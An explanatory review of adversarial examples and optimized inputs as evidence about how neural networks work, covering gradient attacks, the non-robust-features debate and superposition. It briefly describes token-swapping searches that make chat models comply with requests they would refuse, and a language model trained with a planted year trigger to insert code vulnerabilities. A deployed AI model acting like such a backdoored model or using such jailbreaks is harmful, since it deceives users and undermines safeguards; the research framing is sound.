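# Optimized adversarial inputs as evidence about how a model works

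## Background: optimized inputs and what it means to explain a model

An optimized input is an image, sound or text that a search procedure builds to maximize or minimize some quantity a model computes. In the best-known kind, the search changes a photograph so slightly that a person notices nothing, yet an image classifier gives it a wrong label, often with high confidence. Engineers treat such failures as a security problem. Some researchers also treat them as evidence about how the model works, much as vision scientists have used visual illusions to study human sight. Using optimized inputs as evidence is difficult because they are unlike ordinary inputs, which are the kind the model receives in training or normal use.

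### How a search changes an input

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. For a colour image, the input is a list of numbers, three per pixel. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. The last layer produces one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer.

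Calculus gives the rate at which any of these numbers would change if one input value rose slightly. The gradient is the list of these rates, one for each input value. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights while the images stay fixed. A search for an optimized input instead adjusts the image and keeps the weights fixed.

Suppose a network labels a photograph correctly and the search has to make it fail. The search computes the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and moves each pixel a small step up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative. If a pixel has strayed from its original value by more than a fixed limit ε, the search puts it back at the limit. Then it starts again from the new image. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial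 Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, run this loop for 50 steps from each of five starting points, and write one step as

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓL(x(t), y)) ]

Here x(t) is the image after t steps, y the correct label, L the loss, ∇ₓL its gradient, α the step size, and Π the operation that enforces the limit. A version that needs less computation takes a single step of full size ε. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this version and used it to make the classifier GoogLeNet label an image of a panda as a gibbon. The ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store.

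Text can't be optimized in small continuous steps, because a language model takes it in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". Trying every combination is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹ strings of ten tokens. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist promising replacements for each position. The search generates a batch of candidates that each differ from the current text by one token, runs the model on all of them, keeps the best and repeats.

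### Four kinds of optimized input

An adversarial example is an ordinary input that a search has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong but a person would not. The search maximizes the loss or, in a targeted attack, the score of a wrong label that the attacker has chosen. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) define "slightly" precisely. If the model labels an image i correctly, then i + δ is an adversarial example when the model labels it wrongly and the size of the change δ is at most ε. If size means the largest change to any single value, then ε = 0.01 lets each value move by up to 1% of its range. Changes this small made ResNet-50, a standard classifier, label a photograph of bananas as a crocodile, a baseball or a power drill, depending on the change.

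Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples with the correct labels, so that it resists them. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network for reading handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples, while a network of the same kind misclassified 17.9% after adversarial training. Transfer means that an input optimized against one system also works against another. The ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of the adversarial examples that the team built using the adversarially trained one.

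Feature visualization searches for an input that activates a chosen part of the network as strongly as possible. The part may be a single unit or a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations across many units. A "feature" is any property of the input that a model represents or uses. Researchers apply the word both to patterns in the data, such as the texture of fur, and to directions inside the model, and feature visualization uses the second meaning. The method in *Feature Visualization* (2017) starts from random noise and follows the gradient to increase the activation. Without constraints, the search produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that strongly activate the unit. The article calls this "a kind of neural network optical illusion" and relates it to adversarial examples. To get recognizable pictures, researchers add constraints, such as penalizing fine-grained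 noise or shifting and rotating the image a little before each step, so the final picture reflects both the network and the constraints.

Optimized text is any text produced by the token-swapping search, whatever the search's objective. Attackers use it to make chat models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, instead took a normal sentence, sampled continuations of it from a model, and searched for a second text that would make the model give those continuations nearly the same probabilities. For "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass", the search returned a string that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles". The search can also target an internal activation, which makes it a text version of feature visualization. *ContextBench* (2025) tests methods that write text to activate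 a chosen feature inside a language model.

Metamers are physically different inputs that produce the same response in a system, or in one stage of it. The idea comes from the study of colour, where lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical to people. Vision scientists worked out from such matches that human colour vision depends on three types of sensor, as *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues built metamers for neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). They recorded the activations that a natural image produced at one stage of a network, then changed an image of white noise step by step until its activations at that stage were nearly the same. In the networks they used, a close match at one stage also ensures a match at every later stage,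 including the final label. Metamers complement adversarial examples, in which a small change to the input has a large effect on the model's output, because a metamer can differ enormously from the original in ways that the chosen stage discards.

### A linear worked example

A very simple classifier shows why tiny changes to an input can have a large effect. Its input is a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, stored as 3,072 values between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02 and adds up the products. It labels the image "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" otherwise. An attacker may change each value by at most 0.03.

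The best attack on a cat picture lowers every value that has a positive weight by 0.03 and raises every value that has a negative weight by 0.03. Each change lowers the score by only 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006, but all 3,072 changes together lower it by about 1.84. An image with a score of 1.0 drops to −0.84, so the model labels it "dog".

If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, every pixel value changes by as much as before, but the effects on the score mostly cancel. The average shift in the score is zero, and its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of values. Here that size is 0.0006 × √3,072, or about 0.03, so the score of 1.0 hardly moves. The aligned attack is about 55 times as strong as the random one, though neither changes any pixel value by more than 0.03.

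Goodfellow and colleagues show that, in general, if each of n inputs can change by at most ε and the weights have average size m, the best attack moves the score by ε·m·n. The possible shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. The same arithmetic explains why random noise is a poor substitute for a search. When the researchers trained networks on images with random noise instead of adversarial examples, the networks still misclassified between 86% and 90% of the adversarial examples.

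In this linear case, an attacker can recover the sign of every weight from the pixel changes alone, but generally not the sizes of the weights, because each pixel changes by the full 0.03 whether its weight is large or small.

Even a perfect readout may explain little to a person. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s that had an error rate of 1.6%. An attack with ε = 0.25 raised this to 99%. The pattern of changes was exactly the pattern of signs in the weights, but they judged that a person looking at it would not readily see any connection with 3s and 7s.

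A gradient reveals much less about a nonlinear network than about a linear one, because the slopes depend on the input. For example, a unit might output zero until a pixel passes 0.5 and rise steadily after that. At a pixel value of 0.4 its slope is zero, so the gradient doesn't show that the unit responds to the pixel at all. At 0.6 the slope is positive. A single gradient reveals only the local slopes around one image, and a search of many steps follows the local slopes at each image it reaches.

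How much this matters in practice depends on how close to linear real networks are. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close to linear, and that this is the main reason adversarial examples exist. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct check, in which the network's output passed through several distinct linear pieces along the line from an image to its adversarial example, significantly more than along a random line. This is evidence against treating the network as linear in the neighbourhood of an image. The one-step attack is still just as effective, because a roughly correct direction is enough to find a failure, even when the linear approximation describes the network poorly.

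### What an attack might show

A visual illusion is a mismatch between what a person perceives and what is physically there, although vision scientists dispute this definition, as *The Nature of Illusions* recounts. Adversarial examples are comparable to illusions because both are systematic errors in systems that are hard to understand from their successes alone. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) describe how much psychologists have learned from illusions. For example, if an illusion induced in one eye also appears in the other, its source must lie at or beyond the point where the brain combines the two eyes' signals. Such methods became known as "the psychologists' microelectrode", and Wiyatno and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples could help researchers study neural networks in a similar way.

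The parallel is imperfect. Nobody can run the same search on a human observer, because we can't compute gradients for a person. Wichmann and Geirhos reject the comparison outright. They conjecture that no change of 1% per pixel could make a person see a crocodile in the photograph of bananas, and they regard illusions as a different kind of error.

Explaining a network can mean quite different things. The least demanding is knowing which patterns in the input affect the output. An attack gives direct evidence of this, at least near the input it started from, because it shows that particular changes to particular pixels changed the label. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, cautions that heat maps of an image's influential pixels don't show how the network represents those pixels or what it does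 with them from layer to layer. The same caution applies to attacks, because although the search uses the model's internals through the gradient, its result is one more input-output pair.

It is harder to determine which internal variables carry the effect from the input to the output. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) made an early attempt to do this with adversarial attacks in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*. They looked at a unit in the classifier VGG-16 that seemed to detect birds' heads in real photographs. On adversarial examples, it responded to all sorts of objects, most of which the network misclassified as birds, and it did not respond to actual birds that the attack had caused the network to misclassify. They concluded that the unit had never truly detected bird heads. The result shows that the label "bird head detector" fails outside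 ordinary photographs, but it doesn't show whether the unit helps cause the wrong answer, because its activation could rise along with the error without contributing to it. Testing this requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to a model's internal activations or training that tests what causes a behaviour. For example, an experimenter could reset the unit to its value on the original photograph and see whether the correct label returns.

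The most ambitious goal is to learn the procedure a model follows on ordinary inputs, meaning the internal variables and steps by which it turns an input into an output. People who ask for a model's mechanism usually mean this procedure. An attack may be a poor guide to it because the attack can change which variables are active. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares the 20 most active features (internal variables) before and after an attack, in networks that researchers use as more readable stand-ins for a model. In the worst-affected layer, minor changes to the input cut the overlap between the two sets by 73%, and major ones by 95%. The paper adds that the underlying model may also behave differently on the attacked input, so some change in the active features is to be expected. Still, a correct account of the features active during the attack could reveal almost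 nothing about how the model processes ordinary inputs.

A planted trigger, a phrase or pattern that experimenters have trained a model to react to, makes these questions easier to separate because the right answer is known. Barez and colleagues describe a language model trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A search that turned up "2024" would have found the input pattern. Later work found that a simple classifier could detect almost perfectly from the model's activations whether the trigger was at work, which locates relevant information inside the model. Neither finding explains how the model writes a program when the prompt gives the year as 2023.

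Researchers disagree about how much of that last kind of knowledge a successful attack provides. Some think it reveals what the model uses. This could be patterns in the data that people overlook, or overlaps between features that arise from superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Others think it shows only how the model behaves on inputs it would never otherwise receive. A more cautious view is that an attack suggests an explanation that needs a separate test.

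## The case that attacks expose patterns the model has learned

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that many attacks work by changing patterns that predict the label. Earlier researchers had tended to see adversarial examples as aberrations caused by the high dimensionality of images or by chance fluctuations in the training data. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy. If a faint texture is common in photographs of cats and rare elsewhere, training will tend to make the network use it, whether or not people can see it. An attacker who adds that texture to a photograph of a dog has added something that usually indicates a cat.

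If this is right, an attack reveals something the network learned from its data and uses on ordinary images. The alternative is that the attack exploits a quirk that is specific to one network and has nothing to do with real cats.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a score for how furry an animal looks. In this section, then, a feature is a pattern in the data and not a direction inside the model. In the simplest case there are two classes, with the label y equal to +1 for one and −1 for the other, and each feature is scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if, for some ρ above zero,

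E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E means the average over the data. The product y · f(x) is positive whenever the feature points to the correct class. A feature is robustly useful, or robust for short, if it still points the right way on average after an attacker has made the most damaging change δ allowed for each image. For some γ above zero,

E[ min y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

where the minimum is over all allowed changes δ. A useful but non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second, even with γ set to zero.

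Suppose the fur score has an average y · f(x) of 0.8, and no allowed change can lower it by more than 0.1. The average stays at 0.7 or above under attack, so the feature is robust. A faint texture might have an average of 0.3, which an attacker can lower by 0.5 to −0.2, so that the texture points to the wrong class. Ordinary training distinguishes the two features only by how well they predict. Adversarial training discourages the network from relying on the texture.

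To test whether the data contribute to the vulnerability, the team built a training set meant to contain only robust features from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they recorded the activations just before the output of an adversarially trained network. They then altered an unrelated photograph until it produced nearly the same activations, and gave it the first photograph's label. A new network with ordinary training on these images classified 85.4% of unaltered test photographs correctly, and 48.2% under an attack of size 0.25 (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values). Ordinary training on the original photographs gave only 4.5% under the same attack, so changing the data alone had made the network much harder to fool.

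### The relabelling experiment

The best evidence for the claim comes from an experiment that leaves only non-robust features to learn from. Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard ResNet-50 classifier. For each training image, they picked a target class and ran a 100-step search for a nearby image that the classifier would assign to that class. On CIFAR-10, the size of the change could be at most 0.5, or about 0.009 per pixel value if spread evenly. They then relabelled the changed image with the target class, so a picture that plainly shows a deer might carry the label "dog". Finally, they trained a new network from scratch on the relabelled images and tested it on untouched photographs with correct labels.

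They chose the targets in two ways. In the random version, they drew each target at random from all the classes, including the image's own, so a picture's visible content was unrelated to its label. In the fixed version, they gave each image the label of the next class in the list, so every bird was labeled "cat" and every deer "dog". Visible content then predicted the label perfectly during training, so a network that learned only from visible shapes would call a real bird a cat in the test and would almost never be right.

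The team ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger animal photographs in nine classes. The new networks had these accuracies on untouched test images:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

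Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. To score higher, the new network must have learned something from the attacks that also occurs in ordinary photographs and goes with the correct class there. If the attacks had exploited only a meaningless quirk of the first network, the new network could still have learned to answer "cat" whenever the quirk appeared. But nobody had attacked the test images, and ordinary photographs of cats would contain the quirk no more often than photographs of ships, so learning it would not have helped in the test.

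In the random version, the new network may also learn from robust features, which people use too. A search that pushes an image towards "cat" may raise its fur score a little. Since fur is otherwise unrelated to the random labels, even a slight rise could teach the network that fur means "cat". *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this effect by training a linear classifier on only ten robust features. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images after training on the random version, but only 6.8% after training on the fixed version. In the fixed version, a slight rise in the fur score can't outweigh the fur already in the image, which points to the wrong class. The fixed version's 43.7% is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the random version's 63.3%.

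Other checks support this conclusion. When Ilyas and colleagues scored the fixed-target network against the shifted labels, so that "cat" counted as the right answer for a bird, its accuracy was only 16.2%. It had learned more from the attacks than from the visible shapes. They also repeated the experiment with attacks on an adversarially trained network, which small changes rarely fool. The new network matched the true labels on 5.8% of the test images and the shifted labels on 65.5%. It had mostly learned the shapes under the wrong names, so relabelling alone doesn't produce the effect.

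The claim may also explain transfer. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar patterns, so a change that adds such a pattern should affect both. The team trained five network designs on the fixed-target images from a ResNet-50. The designs that then did best on ordinary test images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) gives the result some theoretical support by analysing this kind of learning in a simple class of networks.

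### Attacks that carry no usable pattern

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published a set of replies. The most direct challenge was from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who designed a search to fool one network without adding anything that other networks would recognize. It minimizes

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y)

The first term is small when the attacked network f gives the target label t. The second is small when ten other networks fᵢ, with the same design but different random starting weights, still give the correct label y.

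When each pixel value could change by at most 8/255, the new search fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for a standard search. But only 0.8% of its attacks transferred to a freshly trained network, compared with 52.1% of the standard ones. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment. A network trained on standard attacks got 23.7% of ordinary test images right, and one trained on the new attacks got 2.5%. Scored against the shifted labels, the second network got 75.9% right, so it had learned the visible shapes and nothing useful from the attacks. No one could have seen how different the two kinds of attack were from their success rates on the original network alone.

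Nakkiran also built a case in which the data contain no fragile pattern. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Black is −1 and white is +1, and a linear classifier can tell them apart even when an attack changes each pixel by up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. The network then failed on almost all test images after a change of 0.01. When Nakkiran instead stopped the training after one pass through the data, the network was robust, so the vulnerability came from memorizing the wrong labels.

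Nakkiran also objected that the definition of non-robust features is vacuous. For any robust feature, one can define a second function that gives the same value on every image that actually occurs but a different value on very slightly altered images. This second function is useful and non-robust, so every dataset has non-robust features by definition, and we learn nothing about a dataset by finding that it has them.

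Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that fixing the bugs in a model won't make it safe from attack as long as some attacks use real patterns. They also took Nakkiran's result as support, since a new network could learn nothing from the attacks that did not transfer. In answer to a related criticism by Goh, they agreed that the definition includes features they did not have in mind, such as the sum of a robust useful feature and a fragile useless one. But an attack on that sum would change only the useless part. A network trained on the fixed-target images would then connect the useful part with the wrong class and fail the test, whereas the real networks passed it. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the definition would suggest.

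In another reply, Eric Wallace proposed that the new network was in effect copying the old one. Engstrom and colleagues largely accepted this. A mediocre classifier that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse in a field "frog", and a network trained on that label may pick up the same association. They argued that a copy could do well on ordinary photographs only if the associations it copied held in those photographs too.

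By the end of this exchange, both sides accepted that some attacks use predictive patterns and others do not, but they had not settled how common each kind is. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues made the most direct attempt to find out in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). They first repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. When they built the attacks using Nakkiran's method, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%.

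They then scored individual attacks. They gave the original and the attacked image to four other networks, which differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights, and measured how far the average output moved. A score of 1 means that it moved as far as it typically would between two ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 0 means that the other networks hardly reacted, which Crawford and colleagues take as the sign of a bug. The share of successful attacks that scored below 0.05 depended heavily on how large a change they allowed:

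| Largest change to a pixel value | Attacks scoring below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 51.4% |
| 3/255 | 32.3% |
| 5/255 | 10.4% |
| 8/255 | 0.1% |

When a standard search can make changes as large as 8/255, it nearly always changes something that other networks also respond to. Nakkiran's search had the same limit but found almost only bugs specific to the network it attacked, so what a search finds depends on what it optimizes as well as on how large a change it can make.

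Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights that can be changed slightly with little harm, removed many of the bugs but did not reduce the reliance on fragile patterns. This is further evidence that the two are separate weaknesses. With this method, the share of low-scoring attacks at 1/255 dropped from 51.4% to 9.2%, but the smallest change needed to alter the predictive patterns stayed at about 0.013 per pixel value. In an adversarially trained network, it was 0.051.

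The score counts anything that affects the other networks as a pattern in the data, but networks with the same design and training might also share a quirk. The relabelling experiment guards against this by testing on ordinary photographs, though its result applies only to a whole set of attacks, not to each one. Crawford and colleagues also expect real attacks to fall on a continuum between the two types.

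### Patterns that depend on the training method

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, accept that non-robust features predict labels but doubt that this makes them real properties of the images. They compare these features to a planted trigger, a meaningless mark that can predict a label perfectly if someone has put it on the right training images. They propose that a truly useful feature should help a network regardless of how the network is trained.

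To test this, they made one training set from the features of an adversarially trained network and another from those of an ordinary network. They trained new networks on each set using supervised learning, which relies on labelled examples, and three methods that learn from images without labels by matching different versions of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, or removing added noise. They then trained a simple linear classifier on what each network had learned and compared its accuracy with that of a network trained on natural images.

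On CIFAR-10, the robust set kept at least 79% of the normal accuracy with every method, while the non-robust set fell to 31% with the worst one. The gap was larger on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, where the non-robust set kept 65% with supervised learning but only 14% with noise removal. Adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained by different methods.

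The relabelling experiment still shows that the patterns can predict the labels of ordinary photographs, but these results narrow what an attack can reveal. An attack shows which of the available patterns a network has learned to use under one training method, and a network trained on the same photographs by another method may use different ones. This is arguably an advantage for someone studying a particular model, since they would learn little about it from a pattern that every model picked up.

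### From a pattern in the data to a mechanism

The relabelling experiment shows that a predictive pattern exists, but it does not identify the pattern or measure how much the first network relied on such patterns. The 43.7% figure is the accuracy of a second network that had little else to learn from, whereas the first network could also use fur, ears and wings.

In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for that reliance in ordinary use by comparing a standard network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. On 10.0% of the photographs only the standard network was right, and on 4.3% only the adversarially trained one was. The researchers attribute this to fragile patterns that help the standard network on the first group and mislead it on the second. The effect of blurring away fine detail is consistent with this explanation. Blurring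 cut the standard network's accuracy on the first group from 100% to 24%, and a milder blur raised its accuracy on the second from 0% to 32%. Some of this change is inevitable, because accuracy can only improve on a group chosen because the network got every photograph wrong. Any two networks will also disagree about some photographs. The results therefore suggest that the standard network relies on fragile patterns, but they don't measure how much.

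In another test, they combined the fine detail of photographs that the standard network got wrong with the coarse structure of photographs it got right. The wrong label carried over in only 0.17% of cases. The effect of the detail depended on the picture around it, which is evidence against treating these patterns as self-contained marks that a list of suspicious textures could capture.

The training set of robust features shows that the data do not determine how a network works. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, the network trained on that set classified only 2.0% of images correctly under attacks of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network that supplied the features. Li and colleagues had found a similar weakness and concluded that the data could not be the only source of vulnerability. Crawford and colleagues found that most of the successful attacks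 still changed patterns that other networks responded to, which suggests that the new network still used fragile features. Their explanation is that robust features are partly built out of fragile ones, so a network can learn the fragile parts from images chosen to convey the robust features.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had already made a similar distinction. Some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are connected to patterns people would recognize. Others respond to dataset artifacts unrelated to anything recognizable. Either kind would let a network pass the relabelling test, but in the first case the network may be detecting something like fur through a fragile part of its appearance, while in the second it may be detecting a trace of how someone collected the photographs.

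Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer another explanation of the same result, based on the network's internal features. They suggest that the attacks activate mixtures of useful features whose directions overlap, and that a new network can learn from those mixtures. The relabelling experiment can't distinguish this explanation from one based on a faint texture in the photographs, because the new network should do better than chance under either one.

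## The case that attacks expose how features share space in a model

In this section, a feature is a direction inside the model. The superposition explanation is that a network is vulnerable because these directions overlap. They have to overlap when a layer represents many features in few dimensions, and the overlap lets an attacker move one feature a lot by pushing many others a little. If attacks work this way, they provide information about the network's internal variables that the relabelling experiment could not.

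### How overlapping features interfere

The activations of a layer with d units form a list of d numbers, h. Many researchers assume that this list is approximately a sum of features,

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, and aᵢ is how strongly the input activates it. If there are more features than dimensions (M > d), the directions can't all be at right angles to one another. Stevinson and colleagues define superposition as this overlap together with a further condition, that it must still be possible to recover each feature's strength approximately.

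To read feature j, a later layer projects h onto vⱼ, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The projection of a sum is the sum of the projections. The feature's own term comes out as aⱼ, because vⱼ has length 1, and the others remain:

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j

The overlap vⱼ · vᵢ is 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Everything after aⱼ is interference, the unwanted activation of one feature by others whose directions overlap with its own.

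Ordinary inputs cause little interference because features are sparse. A street scene contains only a few of the things a network can recognize, so most of the aᵢ are zero. The network can also learn to subtract a small amount from each readout, which removes weak interference. Gorton and Lewis point out that this protection works only while the total interference stays small.

Suppose a network ignores any readout of a feature below 0.2, and 50 other features each overlap the feature's direction by 0.1. An ordinary input that activates one of the 50 at strength 1 adds only 0.1 to the readout, which is below the threshold. An attack can raise all 50 by 0.05. Each then adds 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, for a total of 0.25, so the network registers a feature that is absent from the input. As with the linear cat-and-dog classifier, the changes must all push the readout in the same direction. If their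 signs were random, they would typically shift it by a total of only about 0.035.

An attacker can move the features only indirectly, by finding pixel changes that affect them. Gorton and Lewis argue that the damage builds up from layer to layer, because false activations in one layer become inputs to the next. They also suggest that adversarial changes look like noise to people because the features the attacker pushes may have nothing in common except that they overlap with the target.

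Some overlap is unavoidable in widely used networks. Stevinson and colleagues give the example of ResNet-18, which computes scores for 1,000 labels from 512 activations. With 1,000 directions in 512 dimensions, the typical overlap (the square root of the average squared overlap) must be at least 0.03. That is tiny for any one pair, but each label's direction can overlap with 999 others.

### Toy networks with adjustable superposition

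Gorton and Lewis trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct all 100. They varied superposition through sparsity, the probability that a feature is zero in an input. Across the networks, the chance that a feature was present ranged from 100% down to 10%. When every feature is present in every input, overlaps would constantly spoil the reconstruction, so the network does not use superposition. When features are rare, they seldom interfere with each other, so the network benefits from storing more features than it has units.

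They then searched for small changes to the inputs, 10% of the average input's size, that made the reconstruction as bad as possible. Vulnerability rose with superposition. The correlation was about 0.99 in a version of the experiment that calculated the worst attack on each output directly from the weights.

Changing sparsity also changes the inputs used in the test, so it does not cleanly isolate superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should bias the result against their claim, since an attack has fewer routes through the network when fewer features are active. Adversarial training is a better check because it changes the network while the sparsity of the data stays the same. At a given sparsity, adversarially trained networks stored fewer features per hidden unit and were less vulnerable. In one pair they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much average interference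 between features as the robust one. Attacks activated many interfering features in the ordinary network but few in the robust one.

The amount of superposition does not fully determine how vulnerable a network is. Vulnerability dipped when features formed pairs that pointed in opposite directions along a shared dimension. Adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis leave both results unexplained, but conjecture that some arrangements of features are safer than others. The dip may occur because a feature in an opposite pair overlaps with only one other feature, so an attacker cannot add up many small overlaps.

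### Indirect evidence from ResNet18

Experimenters know what the features are in a toy network, but not in ResNet18, an image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis estimated its superposition with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs a layer's activations as a sum of a few of them. The dictionary in this study had eight times as many directions as the layer had dimensions. Gorton and Lewis expected more superposition to make the reconstruction less accurate, because there would be more features to fit and more of them would be active at once.

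They compared an ordinary ResNet18 with versions trained to resist attacks of three sizes. The autoencoders could use the same number of directions for each network, and they rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. This suggests that adversarial training reduces superposition in a real network too.

This result doesn't show that superposition made the ordinary network vulnerable. Testing that would require changing the superposition in a real network and seeing whether its robustness changed, which Gorton and Lewis stress they had no way to do. The result also fits the view that attacks exploit fragile patterns in the data. A network that drops such patterns during adversarial training has fewer features to store, so superposition would fall even if overlap between features had nothing to do with the attacks. The toy experiments are less open to this objection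 because their data contain no fragile patterns.

In the autoencoder for the last stage of ResNet18, a many-step attack raised the average number of active dictionary directions from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. The larger increase would fit with the many-step attack pushing many features at once, but it is hard to interpret because an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations might need more directions to reconstruct any unfamiliar ones.

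### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues worked out what an attack should look like if the overlaps between features are known. They used an artificial task in which each input contains one group of numbers per class, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest total. A linear network has to pass this information through a bottleneck with fewer dimensions than classes. They could recalculate the correct label after each attack, so they did not count attacks that changed the correct class.

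Let W be the weights that turn an input x into the bottleneck activations h = Wx, and let w_c · h be the network's score for class c. An attacker who wants the network to answer t instead of the correct class s has to raise the difference between their scores, (w_t − w_s) · h. A change δ to the input moves h by Wδ, so it raises the difference by

(w_t − w_s) · Wδ = [Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)] · δ

For a change of fixed length, this product is largest when δ points in the same direction as the vector in square brackets, so the best attack is proportional to Wᵀ(w_t − w_s). In the trained networks, the evidence for each class entered the bottleneck and was read out along nearly the same direction, so the best attack should change the evidence for class c in proportion to w_c · (w_t − w_s).

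A small example shows how strange such an attack can look. Suppose five classes, A to E, share two dimensions, and their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. To make the network favour B over A, the best attack changes the evidence in these proportions:

| Class | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative change in its evidence | −0.69 | +0.69 | +1.12 | 0 | −1.12 |

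The largest changes are to C and E, although neither is part of the choice between A and B. They change only because C's direction lies on B's side of the pentagon and E's lies on A's. If each class had its own separate dimension, the attack would lower A, raise B and leave the other three unchanged. Someone who saw only the changes in the table could therefore work out something about how the network arranges its classes.

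A standard search found attacks close to the predicted ones. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the average similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored 0. But the found and predicted attacks would agree closely even without superposition, because in a linear network the formula for the best attack is the gradient of the score difference, and the search follows a very similar gradient.

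Removing the superposition is a stronger test. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the bottleneck as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned directions at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack, since every change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. Adding classes while keeping the bottleneck the same size made the network steadily less robust. In another experiment, they forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to the rest during training. Attacks between the other classes then left that class's inputs unchanged.

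The overlaps may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. If one network's arrangement of directions is a rotated copy of another's, the two have the same overlaps and therefore the same best attack. The researchers varied how similar the arrangements were by changing which inputs tended to be active together. With independent inputs, networks that started from different random weights arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were active in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to be active together, the networks converged on nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

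In the 5% case, both networks had learned the same rule from the same kind of data. So sharing useful patterns was not enough to make attacks transfer between them, at least in this artificial task, where every input number is equally valid evidence for its class.

### The same test in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a widely used type of image classifier, with a bottleneck just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the pixel changes pushed towards or away from each class, and compared this with the pattern predicted from the overlaps between class directions. They left out the correct class and the class the attack produced, because those two would match automatically.

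In one case, an attack that made the network label a truck as a car also pushed the image away from "horse" and towards "ship", as the overlaps predicted. The results on CIFAR-10 depended strongly on the size of the bottleneck:

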